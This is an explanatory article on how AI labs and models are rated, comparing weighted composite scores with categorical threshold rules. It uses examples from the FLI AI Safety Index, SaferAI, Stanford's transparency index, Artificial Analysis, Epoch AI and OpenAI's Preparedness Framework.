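# Composite scores and categorical rules for rating AI labs and models

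## What is rated, and the two kinds of rating

Non-profit groups, testing firms and public authorities rate artificial intelligence companies ("labs") and their models. Some publish a composite score, a single number or grade that combines several weighted measurements. Others apply a categorical rule, a stated set of conditions that assigns a lab or model to a class such as pass, fail or "high risk". The two methods can produce opposite results even when everyone accepts the same measurements.

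Suppose a rater scores two invented labs from 0 to 100 in three areas.

| | Testing | Security | Disclosure | Average | At least 50 in every area? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 90 | 35 | 85 | 70 | No |
| Lab B | 65 | 55 | 60 | 60 | Yes |

With equal weights, Lab A's average is ten points higher than Lab B's. A rule that requires at least 50 in every area passes only Lab B. In the average, Lab A's testing and disclosure scores make up for its weak security, a property called compensation. Under the rule, Lab A would fail even if it scored 100 in both other areas.

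The two ratings also disagree under some unequal weightings. If the rater gives security a larger share and splits the rest evenly between the other two areas, Lab A stays ahead on the composite until security carries about 56% of the total. The rule's result depends on the minimum score it requires. Both labs pass if the minimum is 35, and neither passes if it is 60.

### The parts of a rating

An *indicator* is a single thing that a rater measures, such as a test result or whether a company's whistleblowing policy is public. Indicators come in different units, and *normalisation* converts them to a common scale so that the rater can combine them. For instance, if Lab A passed 18 of 20 testing checks, its normalised score for testing could be 90 out of 100.

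A *weight*, or more strictly a nominal weight, is the share of a score that its makers assign to an indicator or group of indicators. The effective weight is how much the indicator changes the final score or ranking, and it can be very different. If every lab scored 80 on disclosure, disclosure would keep its nominal weight of one third but would not affect which lab ranked first.

A *threshold* is the value at which a rule's result changes, here 50. A lab satisfies a *conjunctive rule* only if it meets all the conditions, as in the example. Other rules put a model in a class if any one condition holds. A *gate* is a condition within a scoring system that, if failed, sets the score to zero or caps it, regardless of the lab or model's other results. If the rater capped the average at 50 for any lab scoring below 50 on security, Lab A would drop from 70 to 50 and Lab B would lead. The result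 would still be a composite score, but it would include part of a rule.

### Grades that look like verdicts

Composite scores are often published as letters or bands. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies on their safety practices, and no company did better than a C+. The letters are based on averages on the US grade-point scale, which were 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. A B- is usually 2.7 and a C+ 2.3, and the published grades are consistent with rounding down. Anthropic therefore missed a B- by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, while Google DeepMind got the same C as OpenAI with an average 0.27 lower.

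The F grades are more misleading, because an F sounds like a failed condition. xAI got an F with an overall score of 0.65, when a D- needed 0.7, but it hadn't failed any particular requirement. The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so a rise from D to D+ in any one domain would have added about 0.05, roughly enough to turn the F into a D-. Like the average, the letter grade depends on how the domains are weighted and lets high scores in some domains offset low scores in others. It also hides how close the company was to the cutoff.

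Like letter grades, ratings in words can stand for ranges of numerical scores. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, explained in its post *Towards quantitative AI risk management* that "strong" meant a grade above 4 out of 5.

A categorical rule gives a verdict without calculating a total score. One example is OpenAI's published policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI sets separate capability thresholds for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and commits not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. A low result in cybersecurity therefore does not offset a High result in biology.

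Some ratings combine both kinds, and the wording of the result won't show which kind produced it. One proposal in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared to help the European Commission apply its AI law, would combine a model's results on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one weighted capability measure and compare that with a threshold. The legal consequence would be categorical, but because the threshold applies to a composite, a model strong in mathematics and weak in coding could land on the same side of it as a model with the opposite profile. A categorical rule can also use composite scores. Lab A's 35 for security, for example, might be an average of several indicators. The minimum-in-every-area rule would then prevent a strong area from compensating for a weak one, but would still let strong indicators compensate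 for weak ones within the same area.

### Labs and models

Raters judge a lab on its policies and conduct, mostly from documents, and a model on its measured performance. The evidence differs enough that a reader can't infer much about one from a good rating of the other.

For its index, the Future of Life Institute gathered model documentation, research papers, policies and press reports, and sent companies a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's fullest account of its ratings, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read only safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them.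 They acknowledge that this rates a lab too low if it has good practices but documents little, and too high if it writes down commitments and then ignores them. Their example of the second problem is xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which such results normally appear.

Raters base model ratings on tests they can run themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* puts every model through the same evaluations under standardised conditions, so the results don't depend on companies' own claims. It mostly measures capability, which is different from safety. A high score on a capability test recommends a model to buyers, whereas a high score on a test of dangerous capability triggers stricter treatment under a company's safety framework.

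A single rating can also mix assessments of a lab and its models. Four of the nine indicators in the Future of Life Institute's "Current Harms" domain are safety benchmarks run on companies' models. The Chinese company Alibaba Cloud received a C- there and Meta a D-, although Meta's overall score is clearly higher, at 1.32 against 0.87. The institute noted that Alibaba performed better than expected on the benchmarks. They probably explain only part of its higher grade, since the domain also covers watermarking, past incidents and military work.

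The main ratings in use, with their form and object, are these:

- The *AI Safety Index*: a composite score for labs, averaged from experts' letter grades.
- SaferAI's framework ratings: a composite score for labs' safety frameworks, built from 65 weighted criteria.
- Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index: a composite score for how openly companies disclose information about their models.
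- The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: a composite score for models, a weighted average of nine evaluations.
- Company risk levels: categorical rules for models, in which crossing a capability threshold calls for stronger safeguards or a halt.
- The "systemic risk" class in the EU AI Act: a categorical rule for models, with a legal presumption that applies when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

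### Who uses ratings, and for what

Buyers use model ratings to draw up a shortlist. An article in Fortune (2025) argued that companies that choose on leaderboards alone risk wasted budgets and field-specific errors that benchmark scores rarely capture. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index may not apply directly to every use. Lab ratings help buyers decide whether to trust a supplier and what to demand from it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the index to corporate technology departments as a guide to vendor governance, not as a certification of any model. It advised procurement teams to request current evaluation results, incident-response procedures and explanations for any material change in a vendor's safety commitments.

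Journalists mostly want a result that fits in a headline, and composite scores give them one. eWeek's headline reported that the highest grade was a C+. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) summarized an earlier round of SaferAI's percentage scores in its headline. The Future of Life Institute lists The New York Times, the Financial Times, Reuters and Nature among the outlets that featured the previous edition of its index.

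Investors use ratings to influence companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that scores large companies on social goals, convenes a coalition whose 64 investors manage $11.3 trillion and press technology companies for better AI policies. The Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) describes its benchmark of 200 firms as a major driver of that work and reports that 19 of the first 44 companies approached published their first AI principles within about a year and a half. Some of the companies acknowledged that the coalition had enabled or hastened the decision. It is hard to know how many of the 19 would have published anyway, since AI principles were spreading across the industry at the time.

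A single average leaves room for argument, as a dispute at Alphabet, Google's parent, shows. Alphabet opposed a shareholder proposal on misinformation partly by pointing to its use of the FACTS Leaderboard, a factual-accuracy test that Google maintains. *Preventing Material Risks from AI-generated Misinformation* (2026), a letter supporting the proposal from Vancity Investment Management and the non-profit Open MIC, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro was in first place with an average of 69%. The letter treats this as evidence of an error rate of about 30% on a service with 750 million monthly users. That inference is shaky, because a score on a test suite isn't an error rate on the questions people ask in practice. But first place doesn't show that the accuracy is adequate, either. A rule with a stated minimum would at least have required someone to decide what score is good enough.

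Regulators need a clear cutoff because legal duties either apply to a model or they don't. The EU AI Act sets one with a computing threshold, and a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act provides for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with benchmarks and other indicators of capability. In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) listed six outside studies meant to inform that work, including the proposal for a weighted capability measure. Lab ratings that assess a developer's framework criterion by criterion can also help regulators, by showing which commitments are too vague to violate. This matters under California's law SB 53, which provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues point out, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

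The rated companies also use both kinds of rating. They apply their own categorical rules when deciding whether to release a model, and they can use other people's composite scores to see what to improve. Stelling and colleagues attached suggestions for improvement to all 780 combinations of company and criterion, and the Future of Life Institute publishes advice on how each company could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Companies also contest the results. The French company Mistral, which came last in the institute's index, told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts like its own, where customers can build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

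These decisions call for different kinds of rating. Knowing that three suppliers all passed doesn't help a buyer choose between them, and a regulator cannot tell from a score of 70 whether a duty applies. Neither kind therefore seems likely to replace the other.

### Where the two forms differ

The choice between them turns on five questions, and Labs A and B are enough to show what is at stake in each.

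- How much information does the result lose? An average of 60 fits Lab B, and it equally fits a lab with 100, 80 and 0. A pass guarantees at least 50 everywhere, but conceals whether a lab scraped through or excelled.
- Where do the value judgements sit? In the average they are in the weights, and in the rule they are in the choice of areas and the figure of 50. Somebody has to pick these numbers, and measurement alone won't settle them.
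- Do raters agree? If one rater gives Lab B 48 for security and another gives it 52, their averages differ by little more than a point while their verdicts are opposite. For Lab A, ratings of 25 and 45 move the average by almost seven points and leave the verdict alone. The extent to which raters working independently from the same evidence reach the same result is called inter-rater reliability, and it depends on how close the cases lie to a threshold.
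- How do labs adapt? Lab A can lift its average from 70 to 75 by perfecting its disclosure, without touching security. The rule gives it a reason to fix security, but no reason to go beyond 50.
- What can a reader check and dispute? To contest a fail, Lab A needs to see one security figure and the evidence for it. To contest a 70, it needs all three figures and the weights, and a reader who thinks the weights wrong can recalculate the score only if the rater has published them.

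## How a composite score is built

Most composite scores for AI labs and models are weighted averages. With $n$ indicators, the formula is

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where $x_i$ is the normalised result on indicator $i$, $w_i$ is the nominal weight of that indicator, and the weights add up to 1. Lab A's average of 70 comes from this formula with three weights of one third. If an indicator has a weight of 0.15, a ten-point gain on it adds 1.5 points to the total, however well or badly the lab did elsewhere.

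Before raters can use the formula, they have to choose indicators, gather evidence, turn it into numbers and put the numbers on a common scale. They also have to revise the index from time to time, because companies change their practices and models become too capable for the tests. Decisions at any of these steps can change a score as much as the weights do.

### Choosing indicators and gathering evidence

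Of the main indices, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is the simplest to construct. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. One indicator is whether a company discloses how much computation it used in a model's final training run. Another is whether it measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and the questions used to test the model. The team specified what would satisfy each indicator and gave an example of an adequate disclosure. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, so the total is already out of 100.

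The score has no explicit weights, so the number of indicators on a topic determines how much that topic counts. Twelve of the 100 indicators concern how the company acquired its training data, nine concern computing, and five concern the model's risks. Data acquisition therefore has more than twice the weight of risks. Splitting one indicator about risks into two would increase the topic's weight even if nobody had decided that risks were more important.

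The team asked 23 companies to submit reports on their practices, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team gathered the evidence itself, then used an AI agent to look for documents it had missed and checked what the agent found. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Open companies may be more willing to write reports, or companies may be able to point to disclosures that outsiders overlook. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in, so a low score may partly reflect a company's lack of interest in the index.

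The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a group of seven companies that averaged 36.

The choice of evidence can reverse a ranking. A SaferAI study of 12 safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on the frameworks alone. Meta's framework was more explicit about how the company models risks, and Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Ratings such as AI Lab Watch also count safety research and model cards. SaferAI counted these in its first edition but dropped them, partly because some companies publish far more than others, which could have favoured larger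 companies.

### Turning evidence into numbers

A yes-or-no indicator can't distinguish a thorough commitment from a barely adequate one. Stelling and colleagues instead scored each of their 65 criteria on a seven-step scale:

| Score | How far the framework addresses the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | Bare acknowledgement |
| 25% | Partly, with sparse details |
| 50% | Moderately, with important gaps |
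| 75% | Well, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellently, in comprehensive detail |
| 100% | To the highest possible standard |

One criterion, for example, is whether the company has an executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic got 75% for describing a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a related role without saying much about it, and the median score was 0%. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). For some criteria the raters take the better of two alternatives, so a company can get full marks for having third parties evaluate its models robustly, even if it doesn't do so itself.

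The steps are unevenly spaced because the raters think that telling a missing commitment from a minimal one takes more precision than telling two middling ones apart. On an evenly spaced scale, a 10 would become a 17 and a 25 would become a 33. Most results are near the bottom, so most totals would probably rise, though the order of the companies might not change much. A total of 34% therefore doesn't mean that a company is a third of the way to adequate risk management.

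The raters weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was, calculated a weighted average within each of four dimensions, and then averaged the four dimensions equally. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing and evaluating them, 41% for treating them (its safeguards) and 49% for governance, which averages to 34%. This was the highest score, just ahead of OpenAI's 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%.

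Raising a grade from 25% to 50% on a criterion of average weight adds about 0.4 points to the total. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore equals two or three such judgements out of 65, so the order of the top two could change fairly easily.

These results are also somewhat out of date. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, but Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute.

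### Putting results on a common scale

Artificial Analysis has a harder conversion problem, because its tests don't all produce the same kind of number. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, in four categories worth 25% each:

| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 15% |
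| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Reasoning over long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge (10%) and not making up answers (5%) | 15% |
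| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

Most of these evaluations produce a percentage, such as the share of tasks that a model completed, which can be used directly in the formula. In a few of them, a model that breaks a particular rule scores zero on the task, so these evaluations are themselves small gated systems.

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating instead, a number calculated from head-to-head results, as in chess. Each model does 91 tasks from simulated business projects that span several weeks, working from files such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. Other AI models grade each submission with pass-or-fail checks. They also compare two models' submissions and pick the one with the better analysis or presentation. Artificial Analysis converts the pass-or-fail results into artificial head-to-head matches and combines them with the direct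 comparisons into one rating, so the indicator is already a small composite before it enters the index. The scale is set so that GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a rating of 1000.

The conversion to a common scale is

$$x = \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 counting as 1. A rating of 1000 becomes 0.25. With a weight of 15%, that contributes 3.75 points to an index out of 100. Another 100 Elo points would add 0.05 to the normalised result and 0.75 points to the index.

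Gaining 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index, as much as gaining five percentage points on FrontierCode 2.0, which also has a weight of 15%. The amount added depends on the 2000 in the formula as well as on the weight. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1000 instead, each 100 Elo points would have added 1.5 index points, the same effect as doubling the weight. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's Elo rating when it adds the model to the index, so later competitors don't change the rating, but it may change the conversion as models improve.

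The number of questions in a test also affects how much each one counts. The CritPt subset has 40 physics problems and HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, and each test has a weight of 10%. Solving one more physics problem on every attempt is worth 0.25 index points, 25 times as much as answering one more HLE-Diamond question. The physics problems may be more informative, which could justify the difference, but a one-point lead can come down to four of them.

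When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a score of 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50. Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November with 65, against a median of 40 for comparable models (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

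The "max" refers to how much reasoning the model does. A score applies to a model in a particular configuration, and this setting makes a large difference. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, the same model's scores range from 38 at the low setting to 50 at "xhigh", with 49 at max. That 12-point range equals the gap at launch between Opus 5.5 and the best open-weights model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46. (Anyone can download and run an open-weights model, although the developer had not yet released Kimi's weights.) Anthropic also passes requests flagged by its safety systems to another Claude model. When Artificial Analysis first tested Fable 5.1, these other models produced about 4% of the output.

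Artificial Analysis also reuses its tests in indexes for six professional fields, with weights that reflect how often a capability comes up in that kind of work. AutomationBench-AA makes up 5% of the Intelligence Index but 35% of the index for strategy and operations. The coding and science tests make up half of the Intelligence Index but have no weight in the legal index. A law firm and a software company could therefore reasonably choose different models based on the same test results.

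### Averaging experts' grades

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index groups 37 indicators into six domains. Seven reviewers read the evidence on each indicator, then give a company one letter grade per domain, weighing the indicators as they see fit. They don't score indicators individually, and not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute converts the letters to grade points, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the company's overall score.

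The Summer 2026 results, based on evidence up to June 3, were:

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
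| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Readers can't reproduce the overall scores from the letter grades. Anthropic's six grades average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66, and the other eight companies' grades also average less than their published scores. This would happen if the institute rounds each domain average down to a letter but calculates the total from the unrounded averages. For example, a B and a C from two reviewers would average 2.5, but the table would show a C+, which is worth 2.3.

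The lost decimals matter for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Their grades are identical except in governance, where Alibaba got a D- and Z.ai got an F, yet Z.ai's overall score is 0.01 higher. Z.ai must have had higher averages than Alibaba in some of the domains where their letter grades match, or come close to a D- in governance, or both.

Weighting the domains equally also makes some indicators count more than others. Each domain is a sixth of the overall score, but information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each existential safety indicator would make up about 4.2% of the overall score and each information sharing indicator about 1.7%. Reviewers can weight them differently, so the actual figures may vary by reviewer.

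The index depends partly on SaferAI's. Its four indicators on safety frameworks follow SaferAI's scheme and use evidence SaferAI supplied, although the institute's own panel did the grading.

### Estimating a scale instead of choosing weights

The Epoch Capabilities Index is produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. It treats capability as a hidden quantity and estimates it from the pattern of results on many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*), without anyone assigning weights. Each model has one number for its capability and each benchmark has one for its difficulty, an idea that Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares to chess ratings. Each benchmark also has a slope, which describes how quickly scores on it rise as models become more capable.

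The statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The curve is S-shaped because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4:

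| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Going from 140 to 150 on Epoch AI's index raises a model's expected score by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and by 20 on WeirdML. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, a result on ARC-AGI therefore locates a model within this range more precisely. For much stronger models this advantage disappears, since they would all score close to 100% on ARC-AGI. A test's influence on the index thus depends on how well it separates models at a given level, whereas in a weighted average it has the same nominal weight for every model.

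The method can also compare models that haven't been tested on the same benchmarks. Suppose one model has results only on easy benchmarks and another only on hard ones. If enough other models have been tested on both sets, their results show how much harder the second set is, and both models can go on the same scale. An ordinary average would favor the model tested on the easy benchmarks.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each. It publishes the average of that range and a 90% interval. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5, and a March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with an interval of 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so o3's lead is less certain than it looks from the scores alone.

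The index's scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to these two. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and interpreting them requires comparison with another measure. Epoch AI found that, when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of tasks that models can complete in METR's measurements.

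A composite score that avoids weights still depends on judgement, because someone has to choose the benchmarks. Adding ten more coding tests would presumably pull the estimated "general capability" towards coding. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. Its method needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests with Elo ratings. A test like AA-Briefcase would be excluded unless someone first converted its results. Some scores come from developers, who might report only their best ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards.

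A more basic problem is that the method assumes one number can describe a model. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its field. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for areas such as mathematics and software engineering, and a model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. The method also assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of S-curve. The 90% intervals are calculated on that assumption, so they don't account for the chance that it is wrong.

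The index is also less precise for models that score near the top or bottom of most tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so rating the strongest models requires a steady supply of harder benchmarks. Companies can add their own. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, Anthropic used a version with both internal and public benchmarks to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview.

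Google DeepMind, one of the rated companies, funded the paper underlying the method, and some of its safety researchers worked on the paper. But Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

### Comparing scores across versions

Scores from different versions of a composite index can't be compared directly. On September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort scored 66 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a record at the time. Its successor scored 65 in November, but on version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis had introduced in the meantime. Fable 5.1 at the same setting scores 49 on version 5, 16 points below its successor.

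Similar drops have happened before. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reported a score of 70 for Claude Opus 4.5. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported that the highest score after version 4.0 arrived in January 2026 was GPT-5.2's 51. Opus 4.5 must therefore have lost at least 19 points. In June, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 at launch and 60 a week later, under version 4.1.

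The main reason for these revisions is that the leading models come to score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis removed one test for this reason in June and another in September. Replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers every model's score. If the test has a weight of 10% and a model scores 95% on the old version and 40% on the new one, its total falls by 5.5 points, even though the model hasn't changed.

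In June, version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's index had nine tests. By October, the company had dropped five of them, which together made up 54% of the weight, and replaced the other four with newer versions or harder subsets.

Even small revisions can affect models unevenly. In August, Artificial Analysis moved some of its grading to a more capable AI model. Most scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Larger revisions can also change the gaps between models. When it launched version 5, Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model had widened from 3 points to 12. New models may explain some of that, but harder tests can also spread out models that had similar scores near the top.

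Anyone who wants to follow progress therefore needs scores from a single version. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of language models, stores totals from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and leaves the 5.0 field blank for models without a published score. Artificial Analysis has introduced a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one scale. Epoch AI's index also does this, and shows the frontier advancing by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI re-estimates every model's score with each new batch of results, but describes the resulting shifts as slight.

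Lab ratings have the same problem, and it is harder to solve because raters can't simply rerun a company's past conduct through a new test. The average score on Stanford's transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the 2025 edition was also the first to change the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators on new topics and "raised the bar" for several existing ones, so a company could lose points even if it still disclosed everything it had before.

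The list of companies also changed. Four were new in 2025 and scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, while the other nine averaged about 49. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but left it to the Stanford team in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points.

Some of the decline was real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points even though it submitted a report both times. The new indicators alone can't easily explain that drop, since Amazon lost only 2 points under the same indicators. But the 17-point fall in the average does not measure how much less open the industry became. A better estimate would compare only the nine companies in both editions, on the indicators that stayed the same.

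The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. The overlap makes trends easier to interpret, but the editions are not fully comparable because both additions are in the "Current Harms" domain and the panel gained a new member. When OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, or xAI from a D to an F, the companies' behaviour was probably the main cause, but the new indicators or the new reviewer may also have contributed.

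## How a categorical rule reaches a verdict

The verdict of a categorical rule depends on its stated conditions, but also on what evidence counts, where the thresholds lie, how the conditions combine, what happens when evidence is missing, and who decides. Changing any of these other factors can reverse the verdict even if the headline condition stays the same.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is a good rule to examine because OpenAI has publicly applied it to GPT-6 Astra, a model that reached the framework's highest level. Version 2 was still current when OpenAI released the model in September 2026.

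### One rule in logical form

Each of the framework's three categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) has two levels. At High, a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and at Critical it opens up a new one. For a model $m$, the main commitment is

$$\text{Deploy}(m) \Rightarrow \text{for every category } c:\ \big[\text{High}(m,c) \Rightarrow \text{Safeguarded}(m,c)\big]$$

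The rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk in every category where the model has reached High. A Critical model counts as High here and also needs safeguards during development. The rule is conjunctive, and a model below High in every category satisfies it with no special safeguards.

Within a category, the conditions combine differently. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if $A$ or $B$ holds, where

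- $A$ = without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems;
- $B$ = given only a high-level goal, it can devise a novel cyberattack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

The "or" makes the Critical level easier to establish than to rule out. A convincing demonstration of $A$ is enough to establish it, even if nobody has tested $B$, whereas ruling it out takes evidence against both. $A$ is demanding because it joins several requirements with an unstated "and". A model that broke into many hardened systems only after an expert had pointed out where to look would not meet it.

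Five more conditions determine which dangers the framework covers. OpenAI tracks a category only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such figures are unusual in these policies. In 2025 OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit the criteria and moved it out of the framework, so a model's persuasiveness no longer affects the verdict.

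The rule has an exception for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. The exception is narrow as written, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met these conditions. The exception also means that a model with the same capabilities and safeguards could fail the rule one year and pass it the next because of another company's release.

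### Two kinds of threshold

The capability thresholds are written in words, and no test measures them directly. OpenAI therefore runs automated tests as proxies and sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. It can add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

A score that crosses an indicative threshold is evidence for whoever applies the rule, but it doesn't decide the verdict by itself. OpenAI describes the final determination as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how sound the tests are.

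OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the test results and recommends a level and safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside experts may supply evidence but have no vote.

### One model, from test results to verdict

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model High in biology and chemistry, Critical in cybersecurity, and below High in self-improvement.

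The model would reach the High level in biology if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. OpenAI thinks hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it ran four tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
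| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. That conclusion depends on how the results are combined, which the framework leaves to judgement. Astra would not count as High if a model had to be above the threshold on all four tests, but it would if one were enough.

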